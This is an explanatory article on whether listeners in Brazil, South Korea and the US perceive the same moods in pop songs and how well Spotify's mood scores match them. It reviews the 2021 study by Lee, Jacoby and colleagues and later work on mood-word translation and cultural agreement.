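# Cross-cultural mood perception in pop songs and mood detection algorithms: the study by Harin Lee, Nori Jacoby and colleagues

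## What did the 2021 study ask, and how was it carried out?

Mood detection algorithms estimate from a recording how listeners would describe its mood, such as how sad or energetic it is. In *Cross-cultural mood perception in pop songs*, Lee, Höger and colleagues (2021) asked whether people in Brazil, South Korea and the United States hear the same moods in the same 360 pop songs, and whether such algorithms match listeners in one country better than those in another. Listeners agreed closely across countries on simple moods such as "sad" and "energetic", and less on "dreamy" and "love". Four scores that Spotify computes for each track matched listeners' judgments only moderately, but about equally well in all three countries, although the researchers had expected a better match with the Americans.

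Harin Lee, Frank Höger, Marc Schönwiesner, Minsu Park and Nori Jacoby wrote the paper. Park worked at New York University Abu Dhabi. The others worked in Germany at the Max Planck Institutes for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences and for Empirical Aesthetics, and Schönwiesner also worked at Leipzig University. They presented the paper at the annual conference on music information retrieval, the field that builds software for searching, sorting and describing music.

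Streaming services use mood scores to recommend songs, and researchers use them to predict hits and trace how popular music changes over time. People all over the world use mood detection algorithms, but developers often train them on English-language songs rated by Western listeners. Lee, Çelen and colleagues still described most algorithms this way in *GlobalMood* (2025). Such an algorithm could misjudge the mood of Brazilian songs, or it could misjudge how Brazilian listeners perceive the mood of any song. The 2021 comparison between countries concerns the second problem, since all three groups rated the same songs. Spotify does not publish its algorithm, so the expectation of an American bias was based on common practice in the field, not on knowledge of Spotify's training data.

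### Perceived mood, and how to measure agreement about it

The participants rated perceived mood, which is the mood a listener says a song expresses. Felt emotion is what the listener reports feeling in response. The two often differ. Strauss, Vigl and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)*, point out that a piece may sound angry but will very rarely make anyone angry. In the experiment *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, listeners felt less tragic emotion than they perceived in the sad music, and more romantic emotion. Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, reviewed a decade of such comparisons and found that listeners frequently rated the felt emotion the same as the expressed one, or lower. So a result about one need not hold for the other. In the largest recent study in the area, *Cultural invariance in music-evoked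 emotions*, Yurdum, Simson and colleagues (2026) asked 124,394 listeners in 189 countries how music made them feel, whereas Lee and Jacoby's team asked what mood the songs expressed.

Researchers describe moods either with separate words ("sad", "calm") or with positions on a few dimensions. The usual dimensions are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. A cheerful dance track is high on both. A lullaby has positive valence and low arousal, a mournful ballad is low on both, and a tense film cue has high arousal and negative valence. This scheme is simple but coarse. Strauss and colleagues note that fear and anger have nearly the same position. So do several gentle, pleasant moods that listeners can easily tell apart, such as tenderness and nostalgia.

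The 2021 study compared countries mainly by correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't show whether one country gave higher scores overall. Suppose Brazilians give three songs average sadness scores of 1, 2 and 3, and Koreans give the same songs 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the Koreans rated every song one point sadder, because the songs are in the same order with the same gaps between them.

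Reliability is how similar the ratings would be if other people from the same group had given them. The study measured it with a version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) that counts differences in level. If the two rows of scores above came from two individual raters, their ICC would be 0.8 rather than 1. This version also describes the average of all the raters, which is steadier than a single person's ratings. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, the average of ten such people has a reliability of about 0.71. Any two listeners can therefore disagree a good deal even when the ICC is high.

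### What earlier studies had found

Xiao Hu and Jin Ha Lee (not the Lee of the 2021 study) compared American and Chinese listeners in *A Cross-cultural Study of Music Mood Perception between American and Chinese Listeners* (2012) and found that listeners agreed more with people from their own culture. In *Cross-cultural Similarities and Differences in Music Mood Perception* (2014), Lee and Hu added Koreans and had 31 people from each country sort thirty clips of Western music into five clusters of mood words, with "other" as a sixth option. Two Americans chose the same option 35% of the time, and so did two Chinese listeners. An American and a Chinese listener did so 30% of the time.

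That is a small gap, and it comes from clips the researchers picked because earlier listeners had disagreed about them. The Americans also knew the music much better than the Koreans and Chinese did. The Beatles' "Got to Get You into My Life" divided Americans and Koreans most. Most Americans heard it as cheerful or passionate, while almost a third of the Koreans and almost a third of the Chinese put it in the cluster that includes "humorous" and "silly". All but two of the Americans had heard the song before, but only four of the Koreans and none of the Chinese had.

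Algorithms had also been tested across cultures. In 2012 Yang and Hu, in *Cross-Cultural Music Mood Classification*, trained software to decide whether a song had a given mood, a task on which guessing is right 50% of the time. With their best set of acoustic measurements, accuracy on Chinese songs was 74.7% after training on other Chinese songs and 63.3% after training on English ones. Accuracy on English songs fell from 65.8% to 59.4% when the training songs were Chinese. The cause of these drops is not entirely clear, because editors of the website allmusic.com had labelled the English songs and three Chinese music students had labelled the Chinese ones. The drops could therefore come from differences between the songs, between the labellers, or both.

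In the closest earlier study, *A Cross-Cultural Study of Mood in K-Pop Songs* (2014), Hu, Lee and colleagues collected judgments of 1,892 Korean pop songs, three per song from Americans and three from Koreans. On the five mood clusters, pairs of Koreans agreed 56% of the time, pairs of Americans 47%, and mixed pairs 43%. Agreement in the ratings of arousal was the same within and across the two groups (an ICC of about 0.54). Agreement about valence was low, at about 0.28 within groups and 0.23 across them. Only nine Koreans took part, compared with 134 Americans, so the habits of a few individuals could have shaped the Korean results.

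None of these studies had the same people rate songs from several countries. If all the songs are Korean, for instance, we can't tell whether Koreans agree more because the songs are Korean or because they agree more about any music.

### The songs

Lee and colleagues therefore built a set with an equal number of songs from each country. They started with songs that entered the main charts between 2010 and 2019, using the Billboard Hot 100 for the US, the Gaon chart for South Korea, and Crowley Broadcast Analysis and Top40-Charts for Brazil. They then searched for each song on Spotify and kept the result whose text was most similar to the query. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, based on how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other. "Halo" and "Hello", for example, are two changes apart and would score 0.6. They dropped every song without a match above 0.7. In a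 manual check of 100 songs, 97 to 98% of the matches were correct.

They also removed live versions, remixes and songs without a preview clip. They then kept only songs by artists whose nationality matched the chart. American hits are common on foreign charts, so without this step the Brazilian and Korean sets would have included many American songs. The team identified each song's origin from the country letters at the start of its International Standard Recording Code. Those letters show where the recording was registered, which may not be the artist's home country, so the team also checked the final set by hand. For each country, they randomly selected 12 songs per year while controlling for duplicate artists, which gave 120 songs per country and 360 in all.

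The study drew its songs at random from charts, whereas many others use film music or pieces chosen to convey a particular emotion. Chart songs are closer to what people actually hear, and nobody had selected these for a clear mood. But every song was a recent commercial success in one of three industrialised countries, so the findings concern pop and not other music, such as ritual or traditional song.

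### The listeners and their task

The study had 166 participants: 58 in Brazil, 54 in South Korea and 54 in the US. All had to live in their group's country and be native speakers of its language. The researchers divided the songs into 12 blocks of 30. Each block had ten songs from each country, spread evenly over the decade, so participants heard equal amounts of music from the three countries however many blocks they completed. They could complete up to four different blocks, which took about 40 minutes each, and were paid $9 an hour.

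In each trial, participants heard 20 seconds of a song. They first said whether the singer was male or female. Nearly everyone should agree on this, so it later served as a benchmark. They then said how well they knew the song and how much they liked it. Finally, they rated nine moods, in random order, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very".

The paper reports a total of 11,500 ratings, but its breakdown by country (3,865 from Brazil, 3,859 from South Korea and 3,776 from the US) shows that this is the number for each mood. The total for all nine moods is about 103,500. Each song's average rating for each mood is based on ten to eleven people per country, over three times as many as in the K-pop study. Only about 55 volunteers represent each country, and each rated about 70 songs, so the study samples music much more thoroughly than it samples the people of each country.

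### The nine moods and the four Spotify features

Seven of the moods came from two existing models of emotion in music. One is the Geneva Emotional Music Scale (GEMS), whose developers began with 515 emotion words and discarded those that people rarely use for music. Its nine factors include peacefulness, tenderness, nostalgia, tension and sadness. The other model, by Alan Cowen and colleagues, has 13 dimensions and is based on ratings by American and Chinese participants. Lee and colleagues took the dimensions they found in both models: energetic, calm, dreamy, in love, cheerful, tense and sad. They added "danceable" and "electronic" for comparison with Spotify's scores, and used images to check the Korean and Portuguese wording of all nine moods.

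Deciding where the two models overlapped took some judgment. No GEMS factor is called "dreamy" or "in love", and the nearest dimension to "in love" in Cowen's model seems to be "erotic/desirous". The countries later diverged most on "dreamy" and "in love". GEMS is a model of felt emotion, and according to Strauss and colleagues, Cowen's team did not explicitly separate felt from perceived emotion. The 2021 study therefore took its mood terms partly from research on a different question.

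The algorithmic side consisted of four Spotify audio features, each a score between 0 and 1. Spotify's *Get Track's Audio Features*, a page of documentation for developers, defines them as follows:

- Danceability is how suitable a track is for dancing, judged from its tempo, the stability of its rhythm, the strength of its beat and its overall regularity.
- Energy is perceived intensity and activity. Loudness, timbre and the rate at which new notes begin all contribute. Death metal scores high, a Bach prelude low.
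- Valence is the positiveness that a track conveys, from sad, depressed or angry at the low end to happy, cheerful or euphoric at the high end.
- Acousticness is the algorithm's confidence that a track is acoustic. A score of 0.5 signals uncertainty, and does not mean that half the instruments are acoustic.

The page lists no musical elements for valence or acousticness. Spotify has since marked this service as deprecated. Its scores apply to a whole track, whereas the participants heard 20 seconds of it, and this difference alone could cause some mismatch between the scores and the participants' ratings.

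Lee and colleagues had also considered using scores from the software library Essentia, but its danceability scores for the low-quality preview clips correlated with Spotify's at only 0.28. They attributed this to audio compression and used only Spotify's scores. Two programs meant to measure danceability can evidently disagree a great deal, so the study's findings on bias apply to Spotify's algorithm rather than to mood detection in general.

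### How recruitment differed between the countries

The American participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to pass an English vocabulary test, a test of whether they were wearing headphones, and an attention check. Mechanical Turk is not very popular in Brazil and was unavailable in South Korea, so the researchers hired local assistants to find participants in those countries. The paper describes screening tasks only for the American participants.

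Recruitment methods therefore varied with country. If Americans agree more with one another about some mood, the reason could be a shared culture, or it could be that the screening removed careless raters and people listening through laptop speakers. The K-pop study had a worse version of this problem, because its researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and Koreans through their own networks. The problem remained in 2025, when Lee and colleagues recruited Americans for GlobalMood through one online platform and participants in the other four countries through another, although this time everyone had to pass a headphone test and a language test. Within the 2021 data, the comparison between Brazil and South Korea is least affected, because local assistants recruited the participants in both countries.

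## Do listeners in different countries hear the same mood in a song?

Before comparing countries, Lee and colleagues measured how much listeners within each country agreed with each other. If Koreans don't agree on which songs are dreamy, there is no Korean view to compare with the Brazilian one.

### Agreement within each country

They calculated the ICC for each of the 12 blocks of songs and averaged the results. About 9.5 people per country completed each block. The benchmark question about the singer's gender had an ICC of 0.94. For "energetic", "danceable", "electronic", "sad", "cheerful" and "love", the ICC was above 0.64 in all three countries. Agreement on the other three moods varied more:

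| | Brazil | South Korea | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | above 0.70 | 0.49 | above 0.70 |
| Dreamy | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Tense | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Average of all nine moods | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

These ICCs describe averaged ratings, and single listeners agree much less, even on the moods for which Lee and colleagues described agreement as almost comparable to the benchmark. If the average of k people's ratings has a reliability of R, one person's ratings have a reliability of R ÷ (k − (k − 1)R). With 9.5 people, the benchmark of 0.94 corresponds to about 0.62 for a single listener, and an ICC of 0.64 corresponds to about 0.16. For "dreamy", the single-listener figure is about 0.22 for Americans and 0.06 for Koreans, so one Korean's rating of how dreamy a song is barely helps predict another's.

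The ICC depends on how much the songs differ as well as how much people agree, so a low ICC doesn't always mean that people disagree. If nearly everyone rates nearly every song "not at all tense", a few stray high ratings can produce a low ICC. The researchers suspected that their set contained few tense songs, which could explain the low figures for "tense". A lack of variation among the songs can't fully explain the low figures for "dreamy", since the Americans agreed well about how dreamy the same songs were.

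Recruitment doesn't easily explain the lower Korean average either. The team also recruited through local assistants in Brazil, and the Brazilians agreed with one another about as much as the screened Americans did.

### Agreement between countries

The researchers compared two countries on a mood by averaging each country's ratings of each song and correlating the averages across the 360 songs. For "danceable", "energetic", "electronic" and "sad", the correlation was above 0.93 for every pair of countries. Between Brazil and South Korea, it was only 0.63 for "love" and 0.41 for "dreamy", but each country's correlation with the US was above 0.83 on both moods. Brazilians and Americans gave very similar ratings for "tense", and Koreans differed from both.

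All these figures include a correction for attenuation. Random error in ratings makes two sets of averages look less alike than they would with more raters, so a weak correlation may only mean that the ratings are noisy. Charles Spearman's correction, from 1904, divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √(reliability in country A × reliability in country B)

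For "dreamy", the reliabilities are 0.52 in Brazil and 0.38 in South Korea, and the square root of their product is about 0.44. Multiplying this by the corrected correlation of 0.41 gives a raw correlation of about 0.18. The same calculation gives raw correlations of at least 0.51 between Brazil and the US and 0.44 between South Korea and the US. So even before the correction, Brazilians and Koreans agreed much less with each other than with Americans.

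The corrected figure estimates how strongly the two countries' average ratings would correlate if each country had an unlimited number of similar raters. According to *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (2020), Spearman's formula is theoretically unbiased when the errors are simple and uncorrelated. That is a reasonable assumption here because different people rated the songs in each country. Even when the corrected correlation is close to 1, people within each country can disagree a great deal.

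When reliability is low, the corrected correlation is also imprecise. Dividing by 0.44 more than doubles both the correlation and any error in it. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) illustrated this with simulated psychological tests in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*. In one example, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.78 to 0.33, about the same proportion as from 0.41 to 0.18. In a small simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. About a tenth were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation.

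Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, derived a confidence interval that allows for error in the reliabilities as well as in the correlation. If we treat the nine or ten listeners as the items of a test, his formula gives a rough 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.64 around the 0.41. The true match between Brazilians and Koreans on "dreamy" could therefore be weak or moderate, but it is probably well below 0.83.

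The exact figures for "dreamy" are also questionable because they lie close to a mathematical limit. If American ratings correlate at 0.83 with both Brazilian and Korean ratings, the correlation between Brazilian and Korean ratings cannot be lower than 0.38. If both American correlations were 0.85, the minimum would be about 0.45, which is higher than the reported 0.41. Taken literally, the three correlations mean that the American view of dreaminess lies almost exactly halfway between the other two. That could be true, but error in the estimates seems at least as likely.

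"Love" is better evidence of a cultural difference. Koreans largely agreed with one another about which songs express love, and so did Brazilians, but the two groups partly disagreed. The correlation between them, corrected for reliability, was 0.63. Reliability was above 0.64 in every country, so the raw correlation must have been at least 0.40, and Moss's formula gives a margin of at most about 0.14 on either side of the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues wrote of "little agreement" between the two groups, which overstates the difference.

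The researchers concluded that complex moods may lack musical features that people everywhere recognise. They found the differences striking because Brazil and South Korea are both highly globalised, and they expected much larger differences in small-scale societies. But ratings alone can't show whether Brazilians and Koreans heard the songs differently or understood the mood words differently.

### Do people agree more about their own country's music?

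Participants knew the songs from their own country best. Brazilians and Koreans were fairly familiar with American songs but hardly knew each other's, and Americans knew very little of either. This may partly explain why Brazilians and Koreans each agreed more with Americans than with each other. People who knew more of the songs also tended to like them more, with correlations of 0.67 in Brazil, 0.66 in South Korea and 0.49 in the US. Even so, Koreans and Americans only slightly preferred their own country's songs, and Brazilians liked American songs as much as Brazilian ones.

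If growing up with a kind of music helps people recognise its moods, each group should agree most about its own songs. Lee and colleagues tested this by calculating separate ICCs for Brazilian, Korean and American songs. Only the Koreans agreed clearly more about their own music (F(2,321) = 20.7, p < .001), and song origin accounted for about 11% of the variation in their agreement. The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test used 324 ICCs (12 blocks × nine moods × three song origins) that aren't really independent, since the same people rated all nine moods in a block.

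Listeners within each of the three countries agreed strongly about the Korean songs, with no detectable difference between countries (F(2,321) = 0.53), even though the Brazilians and Americans had hardly heard this music before. The result therefore doesn't mean that Koreans understood Korean songs better than foreigners did. Koreans agreed less than the other two groups about Brazilian and American songs, which helps explain their lower average agreement across all songs. The researchers suggested that Korean pop may have distinctive or even clichéd acoustic features that people anywhere can recognise.

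In the K-pop study by Hu and colleagues, pairs of Koreans agreed more often about the mood of Korean songs than pairs of Americans did. The 2021 study had six times as many Korean participants and found no such advantage, which changes how we might read the earlier result.

In *Are Expressions for Music Emotions the Same Across Cultures?*, Celen, van Rijn and colleagues (2025) reported that Brazilians, Koreans and Americans all agreed most about their own country's music. The team included Lee and Jacoby and used songs from the 2021 set. But the paper gives the same statistics for all three countries: F(2,321) = 20.7, p < .001, and an effect size of 0.114. Three groups of listeners are very unlikely to produce identical results, and these match the 2021 result for Koreans in every digit.

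The 321 also makes little sense for the new experiment, in which participants rated 60 songs on 50 terms per language. For example, one agreement score for each term and song origin would make 150 values, which would give 147 instead of 321. The 321 is probably a copying error. Celen's participants may still have agreed more about their own country's music, but the printed statistics are not evidence of this. Celen and colleagues also cite the 2021 study as support, but that study found the effect only among Koreans.

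Other research leaves the question open. In *Cross-Cultural Biases of Emotion Perception in Music* (2025), Li, Olsen and Thompson asked Western listeners how strongly Western classical and Chinese pieces expressed particular emotions. The listeners found the happy and sad Western pieces happier and sadder than the Chinese ones, the agitated Chinese pieces more agitated than the Western ones, and the calm pieces equally calm. The study measured the strength of each emotion, not whether listeners agreed on which emotion they heard. It also had no Chinese listeners for comparison, so the results could reflect differences between the pieces.

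### A much larger study of felt emotion

Yurdum and colleagues ran an online game from 2019 to 2026 in which 124,394 participants heard short excerpts of music and rated how much each one made them feel emotions such as "joyful", "tearful" or "dreamy". The terms came from a 25-item version of GEMS, and everyone took part in English. The excerpts came from 276 hits on the Billboard charts of 1951 to 2019 and from 118 lullabies, dance songs, healing songs and love songs from 86 mostly small-scale societies. Of the participants, 39,805 rated the hits, and the researchers compared the 19 countries that had at least 400 of these raters.

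Participants rated only three randomly chosen emotions per excerpt. The researchers filled in the missing ratings statistically and reduced the 25 emotions to valence and arousal. For each pair of countries, they correlated the average scores across songs, much as the 2021 team had done. For the hits, the median correlation was 0.70 for valence and 0.93 for arousal. When they left the missing ratings unfilled and grouped the emotions into the nine GEMS factors, the median was only 0.39.

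Noise explains part of that difference. The median country had 681 participants, who gave about 20 ratings each. That is only about two ratings per song for each of the 25 terms, compared with ten or eleven per song and mood in 2021. Yurdum and colleagues therefore regard 0.39 as a likely lower bound. The higher figures may be too high, because filling gaps with patterns from the whole sample may make the countries' averages more alike than they are.

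The arousal result fits well with the correlations above 0.93 for "energetic" in 2021. The 0.70 for valence is clearly lower than the 2021 figure for "sad", perhaps because people's feelings depend more on taste and memory than their judgments of what a song expresses do. In another study of felt responses, *Bodily maps of musical sensations across cultures* (2024), Putkinen and colleagues found closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.91 between the ratings of Western and East Asian participants. However, they correlated averages for whole categories of songs, which hides disagreement about individual songs.

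Countries agreed even more about the unfamiliar traditional songs, with median correlations of 0.93 for valence, 0.94 for arousal and 0.62 across the nine factors. Yurdum and colleagues speculate that cultural differences shrink when everyone is equally unfamiliar with the music. They add that a lullaby or dance song may work in its setting because it reliably produces a certain reaction. But each traditional song had almost eight times as many ratings as each hit, so some of the rise in the nine-factor correlation from 0.39 to 0.62 could come from less noise.

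The team also estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from countries, individuals and songs. For the hits, valence ratings varied 12 times as much between individuals within a country as between countries, and arousal ratings varied 10 times as much. Valence ratings varied 4 times as much between songs as between countries, and arousal ratings varied 77 times as much. The researchers concluded that culture makes very little difference to what people feel when they hear a song.

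These ratios don't measure what the 2021 study measured. The statistical model had only random intercepts for country, listener and song. An intercept is a fixed amount that raises or lowers every rating from one country, by one listener or of one song. The country intercepts therefore show only whether people in some countries give higher ratings overall. Suppose Brazilians give song A a 4 and song B a 1, while Koreans give A a 1 and B a 4. Both countries average 2.5, so the model would find no difference between them and would treat their disagreement about the songs as unexplained variation.

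The variation between individuals is also ambiguous, because some people may give higher ratings overall only because they use the scale differently. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024) points out this problem and therefore infers personal taste only from the interaction between person and voice, which is how much a person's rating of a particular voice departs from what the person's and the voice's overall averages would predict. A similar interaction between country and song would capture the disagreement that the 2021 study looked for. The music model has no such term, so the correlations between countries are the closer comparison. For felt valence in pop songs, these correlations allow for larger cultural differences than a ratio of 12 to 1 suggests.

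To check that their model could find large differences between countries, Yurdum and colleagues applied it to measurements from weather stations around the world and got very different results. The small country effect is therefore unlikely to be an artefact, but weather data can't show whether the model detects disagreement about particular songs.

The researchers do not conclude that cultural learning is unimportant. They measured immediate reactions to short excerpts that people had not chosen, and they think cultural differences might be clearer when people listen intentionally and engage with the music. They also call country an imperfect proxy for culture, though grouping people by native language instead gave similar results. They note that the larger national samples were disproportionately Western.

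Running the game in English may also have reduced the differences, since it excluded people who don't read the language. As a partial check, the researchers showed that their participants' ratings of the traditional songs (but not the hits) predicted how speakers of other languages, including people in three small-scale societies, judged the purposes of those songs. Because Koreans and Brazilians both rated the English word "dreamy", the researchers could not test whether its Korean and Portuguese equivalents lead people to describe the same song differently.

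## Do mood words mean the same thing in different languages?

A Korean and a Brazilian could both notice that a song is slow, soft and full of echo, but only one might call it "dreamy". Their ratings would then differ even though they heard the same qualities, because they understand the word differently. Lee and colleagues suspected that word meanings explained part of the cultural differences in earlier studies, so they tested their translations before collecting song ratings.

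### Testing the translations with pictures

The team chose 17 Korean and 20 Portuguese words as possible matches for the English mood words. They then searched a stock image library for each mood and took two images. 89 people (38 Americans, 31 Brazilians and 20 Koreans) rated how well the words in their own language fitted the images. If an English word and a Korean word mean the same thing, both should get high scores for the same images. The researchers correlated the ratings across images and, for each mood, kept the English, Korean and Portuguese wording whose ratings matched best overall.

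The dictionary equivalents of "dreamy" are "sonhador" in Portuguese and "몽환적인" in Korean. With these words, the average correlation between the languages was 0.73. It rose to 0.88 with "como um sonho" and "꿈꾸는 듯한", which both mean "like in a dream", so the team used these phrases in the main experiment. The final correlations for the nine moods ranged from 0.88, for "dreamy", to 0.98. "Dreamy" was also the mood on which Brazilians and Koreans later agreed so little.

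The paper describes the chosen terms as "semantically identical", but this test can't establish that. It used only 18 images, two for each of nine moods, so a correlation of 0.88 has a rough 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.95. The team also picked the best of several combinations and reported its score from the same ratings used to choose it, which tends to inflate the score. Only two of the images represented dreaminess, so a word could score well by fitting those two and not the images for "tense" or "cheerful", even if people in the three countries would distinguish "dreamy" from "calm" differently.

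Even if two words matched perfectly for images, they might not match for music. A picture can look dreamlike because it shows someone floating among clouds, but listeners have to decide which sounds count as dreamlike, and people who agree about the picture may disagree about the sounds. "Like in a dream" could also sound natural as a description of a picture but odd as a description of a song. This would help explain why Koreans agreed so little even with one another about which songs were dreamy.

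The test makes a gross mistranslation unlikely. People within each country also largely agreed about which songs expressed "love", so uncertainty about the word is a less likely explanation for the difference in "love". But Koreans and Brazilians could have had clear but different ideas of "love" in music.

### Letting listeners choose the words

Celen and colleagues asked listeners in the same three countries to propose their own words instead of starting from English ones. They used STEP-Tag, which *Words are all you need?* (2022) had introduced to collect varied, high-quality descriptions from people online.

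The study had 672 participants in three stages. In the first, 86 people heard 15-second clips from the 2021 songs and described them with single words in their own language. They also rated the words earlier participants had given for the same song and flagged unsuitable ones. After five rounds per song and some cleaning, there were 150 words in English, 186 in Portuguese and 259 in Korean. In the second stage, 140 other people judged whether each word could describe an emotion in music, which helped remove words like "loud". The researchers kept the top 50 in each language. In the third stage, 446 people rated 60 songs on these words, with an average of 17 ratings for each pairing of song and word.

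The mood words fell into similar broad groups in all three countries, including a large group of lively, cheerful words and another of quieter ones. Koreans and Brazilians divided the quiet words fairly clearly into pleasant ones such as "calm" and unpleasant ones such as "melancholy" or "sad". This division was less clear in the American ratings.

Because everyone rated the same 60 songs, the researchers could correlate the ratings for any two words. "Romantic" and Portuguese "romântica" correlated at 0.82, and "sad" and Korean "슬픈" at 0.73. The researchers also used ChatGPT to translate all the Korean and Portuguese words into English. Direct translations were available for 22 Korean words and 26 Portuguese ones, and the average correlation with their English equivalents was 0.61 for Korean and 0.59 for Portuguese.

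Celen and colleagues called these averages low, but noise in the ratings limits how high they could have been. The four words whose reliability they discuss have reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.72. If two words each have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect match between them would produce a correlation of only about 0.6. If the reliabilities describe half of the raters at a time, as split-half figures sometimes do, the limit would be about 0.75. Most of the translations could therefore be good even with an average correlation of 0.6.

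But noise can't explain the two worst pairs. "Passionate" and Korean "열정적" had a correlation of just 0.05, which rises only to 0.09 after correcting for their reliabilities. A possible reason is that the words differ in meaning. Britannica Dictionary gives *passionate* two senses, one about strong emotions or beliefs and the other about strong sexual or romantic feelings. The National Institute of Korean Language's definition of *열정*, the noun behind the Korean word, describes "the attitude of doing something hard with enthusiasm". Americans may have called love songs passionate, while Koreans used "열정적" only for energetic performances. Confirming this would require looking at the individual songs.

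"Exciting" and Portuguese "emocionante" had a correlation of −0.50, so Brazilians tended to find a song "emocionante" when Americans did not find it exciting. This may be due to a poor translation rather than a cultural difference. "Emocionante" can mean "thrilling", but it can also mean "moving" or "touching", so it can describe a sad ballad that isn't exciting. It is still an understandable translation, since WordReference's entry for *exciting* lists it first, ahead of "excitante" and "empolgante". Brazilians agreed well with one another about which songs were "emocionante" (a reliability of 0.72), so they had a clear idea of what it meant. A fairer test would compare "exciting" with "empolgante", or "emocionante" with "moving".

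Both pairs support the researchers' warning that a dictionary or chatbot may miss what a word means when people use it to describe music. They are much weaker evidence that Brazilians, Koreans and Americans hear different things in the songs.

### GlobalMood: more songs and five languages

For GlobalMood, Lee and colleagues used the same approach on a much larger scale. They took songs from YouTube's weekly top-100 charts for 59 countries between 2017 and 2023, and removed every track that appeared in more than one country's chart, which excluded international hits. They drew 20 songs per country, 1,180 in all, and cut a 15-second excerpt from a random point in each.

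The participants lived in the US, France, Mexico, South Korea and Egypt, and worked in their own language. In the first stage, 778 people worked in chains of ten on a subset of 200 songs. The first person in a chain described the emotion in a song with single words. Each person after that rated how relevant the words so far were, flagged any that didn't belong, such as genre names, and added new words. The team dropped words that more than two people in a chain had flagged. They scored each remaining word by multiplying the number of times it occurred by its average relevance, and used the 20 highest-scoring words in each language in the next stage.

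In the second stage, 1,741 new participants rated how strongly the songs expressed these moods. Lee and colleagues write on the dataset's web page that the scale ran from 1 ("Not expressing at all") to 5 ("Extremely expressing"). Each person rated seven randomly chosen words per song. Participants gave 988,925 ratings in total, about eight per word for each song in each language.

When the researchers mapped all 100 words by how similarly people had used them across the songs, many translations landed close together. They looked more closely at six words with direct translations in at least four of the five languages. For each, they compared the average correlation between countries with a measure of reliability within countries. The last column below divides the first figure by the second, which gives a rough correction for attenuation:

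| | Between countries (interval) | Within countries (interval) | Between ÷ within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.52 (0.49–0.55) | 0.49 (0.38–0.57) | 1.06 |
| Fun | 0.46 (0.39–0.53) | 0.44 (0.27–0.54) | 1.05 |
| Love | 0.44 (0.41–0.47) | 0.47 (0.33–0.66) | 0.94 |
| Sad | 0.41 (0.37–0.45) | 0.43 (0.32–0.58) | 0.95 |
| Rhythmic | 0.38 (0.30–0.45) | 0.43 (0.25–0.53) | 0.88 |
| Happy | 0.37 (0.28–0.45) | 0.45 (0.24–0.59) | 0.82 |

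The correlations between countries look low, but so does the reliability within each country. For "calm" and "fun", people in different countries agreed about as much as the noise in the ratings allows. This is nearly true of "sad" as well, which fits the very high corrected correlations for that mood in 2021.

Lee and colleagues stress the result for "happy", which has the lowest ratio of the six words. Agreement was 0.37 between countries and 0.45 within them. They call this gap considerable and find it notable because many psychologists regard happiness as a basic, universal emotion. But the interval for agreement between countries lies entirely inside the interval for agreement within them. Although this overlap doesn't rule out a difference, the team would need to test the gap directly to show that it is more than chance. A peer reviewer also called the conclusion possibly premature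 because the paper offered no statistical comparison. Even if the gap is real, a ratio of 0.82 means that people in the five countries mostly agree about which songs are happy.

The result for "love" is more surprising, because in the 2021 study it was one of the two moods that divided Brazilians and Koreans, while in GlobalMood it hardly diverges. The new data don't contradict the old result, since they include no Brazilians, and in 2021 Koreans and Americans agreed well about "love". An average over several countries could also hide one pair that disagrees. But if people generally heard "love" through their own culture, some sign of this should appear among Americans, French people, Mexicans, Koreans and Egyptians. The 2021 difference may therefore be specific to Brazil and South Korea, or to the words and songs in that study. This comparison can't settle whether "dreamy", the other mood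 that divided Brazilians and Koreans, varies more widely, because it is not among the six shared words.

### Fixed words or listeners' own words?

A fixed list of mood words makes countries easy to compare because everyone rates the same moods, but people can only report moods that the researchers thought of. In the K-pop study, Koreans had to choose among translated mood clusters from an American website. When Koreans could propose their own words for GlobalMood, their top 20 included a word meaning roughly "appeal" or "plead", which wasn't in the top 20 for any other language.

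Mood words supplied by listeners are closer to how people talk about music, but fewer of them have equivalents in other languages. Celen and colleagues found direct translations for only about half of their Korean and Portuguese words. GlobalMood had 20 words per language, but only six words were shared by at least four languages. Comparisons therefore depend on the words that translate, and cultures may differ least on those words.

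The procedure also affects which words are collected. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that early participants can bias the pool because later participants see their suggestions. Running the whole collection twice in each country reduces this risk. Some words in the final lists don't name emotions, such as "étranger" ("foreign") in French, and a reviewer also questioned "latino". Celen's team had a separate group check for such words, although "breakup" still appeared on the American list. Both studies also asked for single words, which would have excluded "como um sonho", the phrase that matched "dreamy" better than the dictionary word did in the 2021 picture test.

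People may also differ in what they mention. *From Prompting to Describing* (2026) compared free descriptions of music by 70 English speakers and 78 Korean speakers. The Korean speakers devoted more of their words to mood and emotion, while the English speakers devoted more to genre and music theory. The researchers recruited the two groups in different ways and treated the comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that a mood word can be missing from a list because people didn't think to mention the mood, even if they heard it.

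Yurdum and colleagues argue that reducing ratings to valence and arousal may lessen the effect of testing everyone in English, because words for pleasant and for activated states group together in similar ways across languages. The argument is reasonable for broad dimensions, but the reduction loses the finer distinctions that "dreamy" and "love" were meant to capture.

None of these designs fully separates how people hear a song's mood from how they understand the mood words. From weak correlations, the 2021 team concluded that people perceived the moods differently, whereas Celen and colleagues concluded that the words meant different things. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by having bilingual people rate the same songs in both languages. If their answers changed with the language, the words would be at least partly responsible. Researchers could also avoid mood words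 and ask people in each country which songs sound alike in mood. This second approach takes far more work, since 60 songs form 1,770 pairs, and *Words are all you need?* developed its tagging method partly to avoid collecting so many similarity judgments.

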